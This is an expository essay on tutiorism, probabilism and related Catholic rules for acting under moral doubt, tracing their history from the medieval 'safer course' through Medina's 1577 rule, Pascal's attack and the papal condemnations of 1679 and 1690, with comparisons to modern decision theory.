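# Choosing the Safer of Two Permissible Actions: Tutiorism, Probabilism and Related Decision Rules

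## What it means to choose the safer of two permissible actions

Tutiorism is the view that a person who doubts whether an action is wrong must take a safer course if one is available. The name comes from the Latin *tutior*, "safer". Catholic moral theologians argued about tutiorism and a series of milder rules for about three centuries, and moral philosophers and decision theorists have since studied much the same question quantitatively.

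A Catholic who may not eat meat on Fridays is at supper late on a Thursday night. His clock has stopped, so he cannot tell whether midnight has passed. He may eat bread either way, but eating the meat on the table is a sin if Friday has begun. *Probabilism*, John Harty's article in the Catholic Encyclopedia (1911), uses a similar case. Theologians used the term *safer opinion* for the view that the law binds, because whoever follows it runs no risk of doing wrong on that point. The *less safe opinion*, or the opinion for liberty, was the view that one is free to act, and whoever follows it does wrong if it is false. A tutiorist would have the man eat bread. Other theologians thought he could eat the meat if he had good enough grounds for thinking it was still Thursday, but they disagreed about how good the grounds had to be.

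A requirement to choose the safer action is puzzling. If eating the meat is permissible, it is hard to see why the man should have to prefer the bread. If it is not permissible, he never had two permissible actions to choose from.

Someone in doubt about an act has to settle both whether it is lawful in itself and whether he may do it while still unsure. The moral theologian F. J. Connell, in *Doubt, Moral*, calls uncertainty about the act itself speculative doubt, and uncertainty about whether one may do it in one's own position practical doubt. A person who acts while still in practical doubt sins, even if the act turns out to have been lawful, because he has shown that he does not care whether he offends God. For example, if a man may not eat after midnight and is unsure of the time, he does wrong by eating without settling whether he may, even if it is only half past eleven.

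He must therefore resolve the practical doubt before he eats. He can look for another clock or ask a neighbour. If that fails, he may turn to what theologians called a reflex principle, a general maxim for acting under doubt, such as "a doubtful law does not bind". If the maxim properly applies, he knows that he may eat even though he still does not know the time. If Friday has in fact begun, his sin is only "material" (he broke the law without guilt) and not "formal" (he broke it culpably).

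The theologians disputed how strong the case for liberty must be before a maxim of this kind applies. A tutiorist thinks it is impermissible for the man at the table to eat the meat unless the case for its still being Thursday is close to conclusive, whatever the clock would have shown. So the tutiorist is not using safety to choose between two actions that are both permissible, all things considered.

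### Three senses of "permissible"

Sometimes both actions are certainly allowed. In *Morality, Systems of*, Connell counts a person as certain enough when no reasonable probability of the opposite remains, even if error is still possible. People swallow pills without waiting for a chemical analysis, and they drive through green lights although another driver might run the red. When both options pass that test, taking the safer one is at most advisable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of cycling to the shop, which may carry a slightly higher risk of a fatal accident than walking. Many people reasonably accept that risk to save half an hour. Connell excludes such choices from the subject. The theologians' rules concern whether a law binds, not which of two good acts would please God more.

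In a weaker sense, an action is permissible when there is a tenable case for it. A medieval merchant might find that reputable theologians disagreed about whether a certain contract was legitimate. He could decline it without blame, and competent people would defend him if he signed. Theologians disputed whether a tenable case was enough to justify acting. Bartolomé de Medina gave the most famous answer in 1577, which was that it is enough even when the opposing case is better.

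Decision theorists use "permissible" in their own sense, for an option that is best on at least one reasonable estimate of the risk. They call such an option E-admissible. A case by the philosopher Frank Jackson helps to show how two options can both qualify. Jill, a doctor, is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient and the other will kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. The Stanford article gives a cure the value 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. At even odds, B and C each have an expected value of 0 (the average of 100 and −100), while A, treated as sure to bring relief, has 90, so only A is best at those odds.

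Now change the case so that Jill has good but imprecise evidence for B. If *p* is the probability that B is the cure, its expected value is

100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100,

which is greater than 90 when *p* is above 0.95. Suppose that her evidence supports any figure between 0.90 and 0.99. At the low end B is worth 80 and A is better. At the high end B is worth 98 and B is better. Both drugs are now permissible in the decision theorists' sense, and a doctor who says that one must still give A because it is safer is adding a further rule of caution on top of the expected values.

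### Safe from wrongdoing and safe from harm

Theologians called an opinion safer if it kept a person further from sin, which differs from the ordinary sense of being less likely to hurt someone. An action's *moral risk* is the chance that it is wrong, and this can be high even when there is no chance of harm. For example, a Catholic who eats meat at ten past midnight on a day of abstinence may sin without injuring anyone.

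The two kinds of safety also conflict in Jackson's original case, but in the other direction. In one sense of "ought", Jill ought to give whichever drug is in fact the cure, since a fully informed doctor would do so. By that standard drug A is certain to be wrong, while B and C each have an even chance of being right. A doctor who cared only about her chance of doing the objectively right thing would choose B or C, and at those odds she would kill half her patients. Most people think Jill ought to give A, using "ought" in a sense that takes account of what she knows.

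The theologians had noticed that the maxim "a doubtful law does not bind" does not protect anyone from physical harm. Connell describes a pharmacist who has twenty bottles of a patent medicine and knows that one of them contains poison. He may not sell any of them, even though each is 95 per cent likely to be harmless. The maxim might clear his conscience, but it would not protect a customer who got the poisoned bottle. For the same reason, nobody may play Russian roulette at one chance in six, and a jury may not convict a man merely because he is very probably guilty. A priest may not say Mass with a liquid that is only probably wine, since the consecration would be invalid if it were not. Debts are slightly different, because on the view that Harty reports as prevailing, someone who certainly owed money and is unsure whether he has repaid it must pay at least a part in proportion to the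 doubt.

In all these cases, even a theologian who accepts a lenient rule would normally insist on the safer opinion. The lenient rules apply only where the sole risk is unknowingly breaking a law.

Connell also makes an exception for a sick customer who is likely to die without the medicine. He allows the pharmacist to hand him a bottle from the same batch, with a warning, because refusing would risk a greater evil. Theologians would still call the view that forbids the sale the "safer opinion", even though following it makes the customer more likely to die.

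### Uncertainty about facts, about probabilities and about morality

The man at supper knows the law but not the time, so his doubt is about a fact. Connell illustrates the difference between doubts of fact and doubts of law with the rule that Catholics fast for an hour before Communion. Someone who cannot remember when he last ate has a doubt of fact, while someone who knows he ate 55 minutes ago but wonders whether that is close enough to an hour has a doubt of law. A doubt of fact can also turn into a doubt of law. Harty observes that because the man at supper does not know the time, he does not know whether the prohibition on meat applies to him yet.

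Philosophers now use "moral uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about basic moral principles, which is deeper than doubt about the scope of a church rule. A person might know all the consequences of an action that would slightly benefit a human being and massively harm some animals, and be 49 per cent confident that those animals matter morally. More information about the consequences would not help her. Factual and moral questions are often connected, though. If a person may kill a wrongful attacker but not someone who endangers her through no fault of his own, then not knowing the other person's state of mind means not knowing whether killing him is wrong.

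A person can also be uncertain about the probabilities themselves. The pharmacist knows the odds that a given bottle is poisoned, but often there are no such odds to know. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of case. In the first, there is no evidence either way. Picking up a pen with the left hand might, through a long chain of causes, lead to more typhoons than picking it up with the right, and she thinks it reasonable to treat the reverse as equally likely. In the second, there is plenty of evidence on both sides but no clear way to weigh it. A set of probability estimates, such as Jill's range from 0.90 to 0.99, is a common way to represent this second kind of uncertainty. Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with such a set. Some think it can leave the right choice indeterminate, some think it permits any option that does best on at least one of the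 estimates, and others favour rules that still give a definite choice.

### What the scholastics meant by "probable"

When the scholastics, the theologians and philosophers of the medieval universities and their successors, called an opinion probable, they usually meant that it had the kind of support that entitles a person to take it seriously. Their main source was Aristotle's definition of a reputable opinion as one accepted by everyone, by most people, or by the wise. In practice "the wise" meant experts, each in his own field. The scholastics were not estimating frequencies or degrees of belief, and *Probability in Medieval and Renaissance Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) explains that nobody had a calculus of probabilities before the seventeenth century. Modern readers tend to take "a probable opinion" to mean "an opinion with a probability above one half", which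 makes it seem absurd that anyone could be free to follow a probable opinion when the opposite is more probable.

Probability in this sense was mostly a status that an opinion had or lacked. Scholastics also ranked some opinions as more probable than others, but they had no unit for measuring the difference. Two contrary opinions could both be probable, because competent people could disagree and hold either one. Someone could weigh the arguments, conclude that a contract was usurious, and still grant that the opposite opinion was probable because of who defended it. This would be impossible if "probable" meant a numerical probability above one half, since the probabilities of two contrary opinions cannot add up to more than one.

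By the end of the sixteenth century, moral theologians distinguished *intrinsic* probability, which rests on the arguments for an opinion, from *extrinsic* probability, which rests on the people who hold it. Under the usual test for extrinsic probability, as Harty gives it, an opinion was "solidly probable" if five or six theologians of notable learning and prudence had each reached it independently, unless an official decision or an unanswered argument had already ruled it out. A single theologian of exceptional authority could be enough. Writers who merely collected other people's opinions did not count, however many there were.

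Because both sides of a question could be probable, people were tempted to rely on each side when it suited them. Harty's example is a priest late on Friday night who has not yet said Compline, the last of the day's set prayers. He is not allowed both to eat meat because Friday has probably ended and to put off Compline because Friday has probably not ended, since he would certainly break one law or the other.

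### The rules from strictest to most lenient

The rules differ in how much support the less safe opinion needs before someone may act on it. From weakest to strongest, the grades of support were slightly probable, solidly probable, more probable and most probable, with certainty above these. When one side of a question was most probable, the other was only slightly probable.

The definitions below follow Connell's encyclopedia entries on rigorism (the strictest rule), *Tutiorism*, *Probabiliorism*, *Equiprobabilism*, *Probabilism*, laxism and *Compensationism*. The names vary between authors. Connell uses "tutiorism" only for the moderate form and calls the absolute form "rigorism", while Catholic Answers' *Probabilism* (2019), a fuller text of Harty's article, uses both words for the same rule.

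| Rule | How strong the case for liberty must be | When the man at supper may eat the meat |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute tutiorism | Certain; even a most probable opinion is not enough | He is certain that it is still Thursday |
| Moderate tutiorism | Most probable | The case for Thursday is so strong that the case for Friday is slight |
| Probabiliorism | Certainly more probable than the case for the law | Thursday is clearly more probable than Friday |
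| Equiprobabilism | About as probable as the case for the law, if the doubt is whether a duty ever arose; notably more probable, if the doubt is whether a duty has ended | Thursday is about as probable as Friday |
| Probabilism | Solidly probable, even if the case for the law is more probable | He has solid grounds for Thursday, even if the grounds for Friday are better |
| Laxism | Slightly probable | He has any slight ground for Thursday |
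| Compensationism | No fixed level; the reason for acting must be in proportion to the gravity of the law and the probability that it binds | He has a good enough reason to eat meat, given how probable it is that Friday has begun |

The two conditions under equiprobabilism are easier to see if the supper moves to Friday night and the man wonders whether Saturday has begun. The law against meat certainly applied to him an hour earlier, so an equiprobabilist regards it as "in possession", meaning that it still binds him unless the case for its having lapsed is notably stronger. On Thursday night, his liberty is in possession. If the evidence is evenly balanced, he may therefore eat the meat on Thursday night but not on Friday night. Probabilists and probabiliorists each treat the two nights alike.

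Compensationists also consider what the person stands to gain and how serious the law is, so their rule does not fit on the scale. If the law is grave and the person has little to gain, an opinion for liberty may be too weak even when it is equally probable, but a less probable one may be enough if the reason for acting is strong. A man who has eaten nothing all day and has only the meat in front of him therefore has a stronger case for eating it than one who has bread but would rather not eat it.

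## From the safer course to the tenable opinion, 1200 to 1650

Around 1200 Pope Innocent III introduced the rule that one should choose the safer side when in doubt, and theologians repeated it for the rest of the Middle Ages. "Doubt" was a technical term, so the rule covered fewer cases than a modern reader would expect. Without that restriction, the rule sounds like tutiorism and would have made medieval moral advice very strict.

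### Doubt and opinion in the Middle Ages

In the medieval sense, a person was in doubt when the reasons on both sides of a question were about equally strong and he could not settle on either. He had an opinion when he had settled on one side but still feared that he might be wrong. The philosopher Rudolf Schüssler (2014), in *Practical Ethics*, explains that theologians had different rules for the two states. A person in doubt had to take the safer side, at least in serious matters, because neither side was more probable and he could choose between them only by safety. A person choosing between competing opinions could normally follow either the more probable one or the safer one.

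Suppose a merchant lends a neighbour 100 ducats for a year. The Church forbids usury, which means charging for a loan. But the merchant would otherwise have invested the money in a cargo of wool and made 8 ducats, so he wants the neighbour to repay 108. Theologians called the profit he gave up *lucrum cessans* and argued about when a lender could charge for it. The safer opinion is that the charge is usury, because a merchant who follows it asks for only 100 back and so cannot be guilty of usury.

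If the merchant has studied the question, consulted his confessor and still finds the reasons evenly balanced, he is in doubt and must ask for only 100 ducats. If the case for charging is more probable, he may take 108 or, if he would rather be safe, give up the extra 8. If the case against charging is more probable, then the more probable opinion is also the safer one, and he must give up the 8 ducats. The choice between the two standards therefore let a cautious man be stricter with himself than the arguments required, but it never let anyone act on an opinion for liberty that was less probable than its opposite. This is presumably why Harty classes Cardinal Cajetan and other leading authors before Medina as probabiliorists.

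The merchant did have some leeway in deciding which opinion was more probable. He could go by his own judgement or by what the "greater and sounder part" of the authorities held. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Probability in Medieval and Renaissance Philosophy*, that part could be a minority if its members carried enough weight, so people often disagreed about which side it was on. If people lacked the training to judge for themselves, theologians encouraged them to rely on the experts, usually through a confessor who had a handbook of cases.

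People choosing between competing opinions still had to follow the safer one where particularly serious harm threatened, according to *Probabilitas* (Schuessler, 2026), a dictionary entry on the School of Salamanca by the same scholar, whose name is spelled differently there. His examples are matters of faith and grave bodily harm outside war. The merchant's 8 ducats would not normally fall under this exception. But a doctor choosing between two opinions about whether a remedy was poisonous would have to follow the safer one, however good the case for the other.

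Medieval theologians also held that taking an unnecessary risk of mortal sin was itself a mortal sin. This made it hard to see how anyone could act on an opinion, which by definition might be wrong. Their answer was a kind of certainty that a person could have even if he was wrong. Jean Gerson, chancellor of the University of Paris in the early fifteenth century, made the term "moral certainty" prominent. As Schüssler explains it, a person had moral certainty once he had met every reasonable demand to inquire and reason carefully. He might still do something objectively sinful, but it would not count against him. A merchant who had inquired carefully and then followed the more probable opinion in charging 108 was safe in this sense, even if the charge was in fact usury. Safety now depended on how a person had reached his decision as well as on which option he chose.

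There were pastoral reasons for wanting this kind of reassurance. During the Great Western Schism of 1378 to 1417, when rival popes claimed the obedience of Christians, treatises on how to treat scruples spread across Europe. A scruple was an excessive or unreasonable fear of having sinned. Someone with scruples can find a possible sin in almost anything, so a rule of always taking the safer side would make him worse.

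The medieval rules did not specify how much extra probability would make up for a given loss of safety, and Schüssler finds no standard for weighing the two in the scholastic tradition. The scholastics came closer to one when they wrote about insurance. In 1646 Pedro de Oñate, a theologian who worked mainly in Paraguay and Peru, held that the premium should double if the risk doubled. Schüssler points out that this is in effect the modern idea of expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by its worth.

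### Medina's rule

Earlier Christian writers had sometimes resolved doubts in favor of liberty. Augustine thought marriage to an unbeliever should not count as unlawful, because the New Testament did not clearly condemn it. Gregory of Nazianzus defended second marriages on the ground that the prohibition was doubtful. Harty says such verdicts look probabilist, but neither writer claimed in general that people may act against the more probable opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on medieval probability, which Schuessler also wrote, warns against attributing probabilism to anyone before 1500.

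In a 1577 commentary on Thomas Aquinas, Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican professor at Salamanca, made the general claim that it is lawful to follow a probable opinion "even if the opposite opinion is more probable".

| The case for charging the 8 ducats | The older norm | Medina's rule |
|---|---|---|
| More probable than the case against | He may charge | He may charge |
| Probable, and about as strong as the case against | He must not charge | He may charge |
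| Probable, but weaker than the case against | He must not charge | He may charge |
| Not probable at all | He must not charge | He must not charge |

Under the older norm, the merchant had to know which opinion was better supported before he could act on the less safe one. Medina replaced this comparison with a threshold. Once the case for charging is good enough for a prudent person to accept, the merchant may act on it even if the opposing case is stronger, unless the opposing case makes his own opinion untenable.

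Medina could build on earlier practice. Schuessler cites two Spanish works from the 1550s and 1560s on what priests could do in the confessional. Priests were to follow the most probable or the safest opinion, but some guidance also let them accept any probable opinion they thought suited the penitent. Theologians had also sought workable answers to moral problems in the Spanish colonies, and Schuessler counts these among the cases that prepared the way for probabilism. He still regards Medina as its inventor, because Medina turned a set of concessions into a general doctrine that people could attack or defend.

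From the beginning, a great risk to body or soul could override the doctrine. Such risks were more common in matters of religious belief, medicine and the decision to go to war than in other fields. Medina still required the safer course in special cases, but no longer as the ordinary answer to an evenly balanced question.

Critics objected that his rule was incoherent because a clearly stronger case against charging would destroy the weaker case for it, leaving the merchant no probable opinion to follow. Probabilists answered that this depends on where the arguments come from. Suppose the case for charging rests on the merchant's real loss and the case against it rests on an old decree about loans. The decree may be the better argument, but his loss is still real. Even when both sides rely on the same argument, they held, the weaker side keeps some probability as long as the stronger falls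 short of certainty.

This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence. A jury can find the prosecution more convincing and still think a sensible person could believe the defence. But even if the weaker opinion is reasonable, it doesn't follow that the merchant may act on it when he finds the other side more convincing.

### Reasons, authorities and the count of five or six

Before Medina, handbooks such as the *Summa Angelica*, a famous guide for confessors, followed Aristotle in defining a probable opinion by who held it. Writers already used reasons to compare opinions, as when Cajetan wrote in 1525 that the more probable side was the one with better reasons or with more learned and pious supporters. Medina made reasons part of the definition, requiring a probable opinion to be "upheld by wise men and supported by the best arguments".

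Read literally, this definition would undermine Medina's rule, because if a probable opinion needs the best arguments, its opposite cannot have better ones. But the Latin word *optima* can also mean "excellent", and he must have meant something like that.

The distinction between intrinsic probability (from arguments) and extrinsic probability (from authorities) grew out of this two-part definition. Jesuits such as Gabriel Vázquez and Juan Azor led its development around 1600. Schuessler says a reasonable person would assess an opinion on both counts and combine the results. Even on authority alone, an opinion could be probable when its opposite was more probable. The merchant might find that more and better theologians opposed charging, but that enough supported it to make that view respectable.

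The convention that five or six theologians could make an opinion solidly probable gave extrinsic probability a working test. Harty, writing in 1911, reports it as the prevailing view among probabilists of his time and says that experts disagreed about the number, so it should not be attributed to Medina. The number matters less than the conditions attached to it, above all that the theologians must have reached the opinion independently. If four of the five had copied it from the fifth, the merchant would have only one authority. Harty gives the eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori as an example of someone whose authority was enough on its own.

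Critics said that the test was too easy to pass, since anyone could find five or six serious authors who approved of something lax. This worry was reasonable given the size of the literature. Schüssler puts the number of cases in a 1645 edition of Antonio Diana's *Resolutiones morales* at about 20,000. Probabilists replied that the conditions would exclude bad opinions if people applied them properly. But checking whether five authors reached a view independently takes a lot of reading, which was hardest for the people who most needed a simple test.

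The rule also did not help someone who was already sure. A merchant could rely on other people's opinion that the charge was not usury if he thought it was only probably usury, but not if he was morally certain that it was.

### The arguments for probabilism

Harty sets out three main arguments for the view that a solidly probable opinion is enough. He takes them from manuals of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and the replies come from equiprobabilists, mostly of the same period, so these exchanges are not a record of what people said before 1650. The ideas behind them are much older. Aquinas, for example, wrote that a precept binds a person only through his knowledge of it, and probabilists took "knowledge" to imply certainty.

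One argument is about promulgation, the act by which a lawgiver makes a law known:

1. A law that the lawgiver has not sufficiently made known does not bind.
2. If there is a solidly probable opinion for liberty, the lawgiver has not sufficiently made his will known.
3. Therefore, if there is a solidly probable opinion for liberty, the law does not bind.

Equiprobabilists replied that a solidly probable opinion for liberty makes it only *probable* that the law was not sufficiently made known. This leaves open whether a law binds when it has probably not been made known, which is much the same question the argument was meant to answer.

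This reply seems right. Everyone in the merchant's town knows that the Church forbids usury, and the theologians disagree only about whether compensation for lost profit counts as usury. If "made known" means "published", their disagreement does not show that the law was unpublished, so the second step is false. If it means that no competent person could reasonably doubt what the law requires, the second step is true. But the first step then means that a law binds only when it is beyond reasonable doubt, which begs the question because nobody who rejected probabilism would accept it.

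Equiprobabilists had another reply, which is more awkward for the probabilists. Suppose the merchant charges 108 on a probable opinion, and the opinion is false. On the usual view he has committed a material sin, meaning that he broke the law without guilt. But he cannot have broken a law that did not bind, so if he committed even a material sin, the law must have been sufficiently promulgated. A probabilist could deny that there was any material sin. But then the merchant would run no risk of wrongdoing by charging 108, and it would make no sense to call the opposite opinion "safer".

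The argument from ignorance starts from a principle that nearly everyone accepted:

1. A person has no obligation that he is invincibly ignorant of, meaning that he could not have discovered it with reasonable effort.
2. As long as there is a solidly probable opinion for liberty, a person is invincibly ignorant of the obligation.
3. Therefore, as long as there is a solidly probable opinion for liberty, he does not have the obligation.

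Twelfth-century lawyers and philosophers had worked out the idea that blame depends on what a person could have known. By this principle, a man is clearly blameless if he eats meat on a Friday because everyone around him says it is Thursday and every calendar he can find shows the same. Equiprobabilists denied that the principle excuses a merchant who charges even though he finds it more probable that charging is wrong. They argued that ordinary prudence requires him to accept the more probable opinion, and that a person who must accept an opinion cannot plead ignorance of it.

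The weak point is again the second step. Unlike the man with the wrong calendar, who has no idea that he might be doing wrong, the merchant knows what he might be doing wrong. Medieval theologians excused people who could not have detected their mistake, but they told those aware of an unresolved doubt to take the safer side. That instruction would have been pointless if every doubt that survived inquiry had counted as invincible ignorance. The probabilist therefore needs a further reason to treat the merchant like the man with the calendar. The obvious reason is that a probable opinion is enough, but that is what he is trying to prove.

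The equiprobabilist reply has a similar fault, however. It assumes that the more probable belief settles what the merchant must do, and so assumes that probabilism is false. Perhaps he ought to *believe* that the charge is probably usury, but it does not follow that he must *act* as if it were. Probabilists said that a person could rightly judge the law more probable and still not be under an obligation, because the law was not certain.

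The best-known argument is also the shortest:

1. A doubtful law does not bind.
2. A law is doubtful when there is a solidly probable opinion against it.
3. Therefore a law does not bind when there is a solidly probable opinion against it.

Equiprobabilists accepted the maxim but limited it to strict doubt, where the reasons on each side are equal or nearly equal. They said that applying it when the case for liberty is clearly weaker begs the question.

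They were right, because if "doubtful" means "opposed by a solidly probable opinion", the maxim simply restates probabilism. But equiprobabilists could not prove their own version either. They took "doubtful" to mean "evenly balanced", so their maxim restates much of their own system. It also contradicts Innocent III's medieval rule, which required people to take the safer side when the reasons were evenly balanced. The maxim leaves them free in such cases. Anyone who still accepted the medieval rule would reject the maxim on both readings. Equiprobabilists could point out that by 1911 nearly all theologians accepted the maxim in evenly balanced cases about whether a law existed, but that shows only that the two schools had stopped arguing about it.

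All three arguments also depend on treating morality as a code that someone has issued. Probabilists relied on the Church's own rules for reading its laws, such as the rule that unclear wording counts against a lawgiver who could have spoken more plainly. They added that God is no stricter a lawgiver than the Church. This method is sensible for a regulation about fasting, but *Christian Moral Principles*, a work of Catholic moral theology, criticises probabilists for applying it indiscriminately to enacted rules and moral norms. The criticism has force in the merchant's case. If profiting from a neighbour's need is wrong, that does not depend on the wording of a decree, so unclear wording could not make it permissible.

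Many probabilists preferred a practical argument, which does not beg the question. They said that ordinary people can't tell which of two respectable opinions is slightly more probable, so a rule that depends on the comparison is useless to them. Equiprobabilists answered that only a clear and considerable difference matters, and that experts have usually done the comparing already. The practical argument counts against probabiliorism, because a probabiliorist has to make the comparison before acting on the less safe opinion. But it doesn't count against tutiorism, which is the easiest of the rules to apply. A tutiorist merchant needs to know only that asking for 100 is safer than asking for 108 and that the case for asking for 108 is less than certain. To defend probabilism against tutiorism, a probabilist would have to show that always taking the safer course is too demanding.

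Applying probabilism to itself also raised a puzzle. Everyone agreed that a reflex principle has to be certain, since its purpose is to give a person practical certainty that he may act. Critics said that probabilism could not be certain when so many theologians rejected it. Probabilists answered that a person who finds the arguments for it conclusive can be certain despite the dissenters. This is true, but the reply then depends entirely on those arguments, and the three main ones are not conclusive.

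### Opposite opinions on the same occasion

Probabilists did not let people act on two contrary opinions at once when doing so was sure to break a law. Harty gives the example of a priest who wants to eat meat late on Friday night and has not yet said Compline. The ban on meat and the time for saying Friday's prayers both end at midnight, so if he eats the meat and puts off Compline, he breaks one law or the other whether or not midnight has passed.

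The ban on using both opinions follows from the doctrine. Under probabilism, people are not bound by a law when it is doubtful whether it applies. The priest can call each of the two laws doubtful, but if he uses both opinions he certainly breaks one of the laws, because no possible time of night would make both opinions correct. He could instead eat the meat and say Compline at once, or leave the meat and put off Compline. In either case, there is a solidly probable opinion on which what he does next breaks no law.

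The ban covers only what a person does on one occasion. The scholastics did not measure probability in numbers, but suppose that someone acts on five unrelated opinions in a year, each 60 per cent likely to be false. The chance that all five are true is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1 per cent, so he is about 99 per cent likely to break at least one law. Probabilism allows this, although it forbids the priest to break one law for certain on a single night. A probabilist might answer that conscience judges one act at a time. He might also answer that the man cannot tell which of his opinions is false, but the priest cannot tell which of the two laws he is breaking either.

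### Acceptance by 1650

Probabilism spread quickly. Schuessler writes that by the mid-seventeenth century almost all Iberian scholastics had accepted Medina's formula, some with qualifications, and that it was widely accepted in Catholic moral theology elsewhere. Jesuits did the most to develop it, but Dominicans such as Domingo Báñez also taught it. The Jesuit Anthony Terill, who died in 1676, claimed that Catholic theologians of every school had been probabilists until 1638. He was writing when the doctrine had come under attack and had an interest in making its earlier support look complete. Harty names a few exceptions, including the Jesuit Paolo Comitoli, and reports that the Theatine order adopted probabiliorism in 1598. Almost all Protestant theologians rejected probabilism. Serious Catholic opposition began to grow in the 1640s.

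People applied the doctrine to much larger questions than a merchant's loan. Jesuits in Japan sent their moral problems to Vázquez for an answer. In 1648 the jurist Juan de Solórzano Pereira used probabilism to defend the continued Spanish presence in the Americas. Schuessler thinks it fair to ask how far the doctrine helped to legitimise colonial rule. It could have done so because the rule will seldom stop a ruler who needs only a respectable opinion on his side and can employ learned people to supply one. The exception for great risks to body or soul ought to have applied to conquest, but it could restrain a ruler only if someone invoked it.

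Schuessler's (2019) own interpretation, in *The Debate on Probable Opinions in the Scholastic Tradition*, is more favourable. He treats the controversy over probabilism as part of a long debate about reasonable disagreement, in which competent people reach different answers without either being unreasonable. On his account, theologians refined the idea of a probable opinion until it meant one that a reasonable person could assert. Probabilism was then a theory of how to use such opinions in a community whose experts disagree, as well as a rule for settling cases of conscience.

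He gives group decisions as an example. Suppose the merchant has a partner who thinks charging for lost profit is lawful. The merchant thinks it is probably usury, but he regards his partner as honest and well informed, and he can see how a sensible person might hold his partner's view. They have to decide together whether to offer the loan. If each could act only on the opinion he found more probable, they could not reach a joint decision. Under probabilism, the merchant can go along with his partner as a compromise without acting against his conscience.

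This reading explains features of the doctrine that otherwise look arbitrary, such as why two contrary opinions could both be probable and why it mattered that the five or six theologians had reached their view independently. It also suits the confessional, where a priest often had to decide whether to absolve someone who had followed a respectable opinion that the priest thought mistaken.

A theory of reasonable disagreement works less well for a merchant who has no partner. Because other people can reasonably believe the charge is lawful, he has a good reason not to condemn them when they make it. This gives him a much weaker reason to make the charge himself when he thinks it is probably usury and nobody else needs him to compromise. Medina's rule also permits him to make it, and the theory does not by itself explain why it should.

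## Condemnations at both extremes and the compromises that followed, 1650 to 1910

Catholic opposition to probabilism began to grow in the 1640s. It came largely from the Jansenists, followers of Cornelius Jansen, a bishop of Ypres whose book *Augustinus* took a severe view of sin and grace. Pope Innocent X condemned five propositions from the book in 1653, and two years later the theologians of Louvain retaliated by condemning probabilism. The Jansenists adopted tutiorism, and their foremost defender of it, an Irish professor at Louvain named Sinnich, held the absolute form. Meanwhile, some probabilists were accepting opinions that had very little support. By 1690 popes had condemned both extremes.

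### Pascal's charge

The mathematician Blaise Pascal made the most famous attack on probabilism in *The Provincial Letters*, a satirical series from 1656 and 1657. In the fifth letter, the narrator asks a friendly Jesuit what makes an opinion probable. Quoting his favourite authors, the Jesuit answers that a single serious author may be enough, because a studious man would not hold a view without a good reason. When two learned authors disagree, he says, both opinions are probable, and people may follow whichever suits them, even if it is less probable and less safe. He recommends one opinion he doesn't hold himself, that people may deliberately seek out an occasion of sin for some advantage, and says the narrator can safely follow it because able men have defended it.

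The narrator concludes that "a single casuist may make new rules of morality at his discretion". (A casuist was a writer on cases of conscience.)

Sanchez, one of the Jesuits whom Pascal quotes, defended the authority of a single author by comparing him to a witness. If a learned and pious man can convince us that something happened in Rome, Sanchez argued, his word should have the same weight on a moral question. Pascal's narrator rightly finds this comparison odd, since a witness reports what he saw, while a theologian who calls a contract lawful has reached that view by reasoning that other people can check. The comparison also works badly when authorities conflict. If one honest traveller reports that the pope is dead and another reports that he is alive, nobody feels free to believe whichever report he likes. A probabilist could say that he is choosing what to do and not what to believe,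 but then the comparison with testimony no longer supports his position.

The sixth letter also cites Caramuel, a theologian on the lax side, who wrote that the casuist Diana had made many opinions probable that were not probable before, so people who follow them no longer sin, as they would have earlier. The narrator replies that if two people do the same thing, the one who knows these authors is innocent and the one who doesn't is guilty.

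Absurd as this sounds, part of it is true on any view that judges people by their evidence. A doctor may prescribe a drug after reading a good trial, even if prescribing it the day before would have been reckless, because the trial gives her a reason to think the drug works. Caramuel's claim is objectionable because it would apply even if Diana's readers learned nothing from him except that he held the opinion.

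Probabilists answered that Pascal was describing an abuse, and they pointed to the conditions that authors had to meet before they counted as authorities. Terill, himself a probabilist, complained about lax writers and insisted that it was not enough for an opinion to be "probably probable". Mausbach's *Catholic Moral Teaching*, a defence of Catholic ethics against Protestant critics, criticises Pascal's strong bias but also blames some moralists of the period for being superficial and slow to reject offensive opinions.

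The conditions would exclude many of the opinions Pascal quotes. But they do not fully answer his point about single authors, because probabilists still accepted a single author if he was eminent enough, and the dispute was then about how eminent he had to be.

Pope Alexander VII condemned Pascal's letters in 1657, but he and Innocent XI later condemned several of the opinions that Pascal had mocked. Pascal quotes the casuist Bauny as saying that the Church's failure to object to an opinion is a sign that it approves. According to *Sources of Catholic Dogma*, a collection of official church texts, Alexander condemned a similar proposition in 1665, that a modern author's opinion is probable as long as nobody has shown that Rome rejected it. In 1679 Innocent condemned the opinion about seeking out occasions of sin. He also condemned Vázquez's argument that almost nobody has to give alms from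 a surplus, because even kings hardly ever have one. Pascal was therefore right that Catholic authors had taught such things, whatever else his letters left out.

### The decrees of 1679 and 1690

Innocent XI condemned 65 propositions on 2 March 1679. The third was a statement of laxism. *A Decree Made at Rome, The Second of March, 1679*, an English edition from the same year, translates it as the claim that we "act always prudently" when we trust to the probability of an opinion, "were it ever so small". Anyone who defended or published one of the propositions incurred automatic excommunication, which only the pope could lift unless the person was dying.

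The pope rejected a proposition containing the word "always," so he decided only that a slight probability is sometimes not enough. He did not settle how much probability is enough. A probabilist could accept the decree without changing his view, since he already required solid probability.

Innocent condemned the propositions as "at least scandalous and pernicious in practice". The hostile preface to the English edition objects that this concerns only their effects and does not call them evil in themselves. The words "at least" leave room for a harsher judgement, but the preface is right that a pope who forbids a rule because people will abuse it has not shown that the rule is false.

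Alexander VIII condemned absolute tutiorism in 1690, 24 years after Sinnich's death. Harty gives the condemned proposition as "Non licet sequi opinionem vel inter probabiles probabilissimam" ("it is not lawful to follow even the most probable of probable opinions"). Like the decree on laxism, this one condemned only the extreme position. Steyaert, Opstraet and others responded by developing the moderate form of tutiorism.

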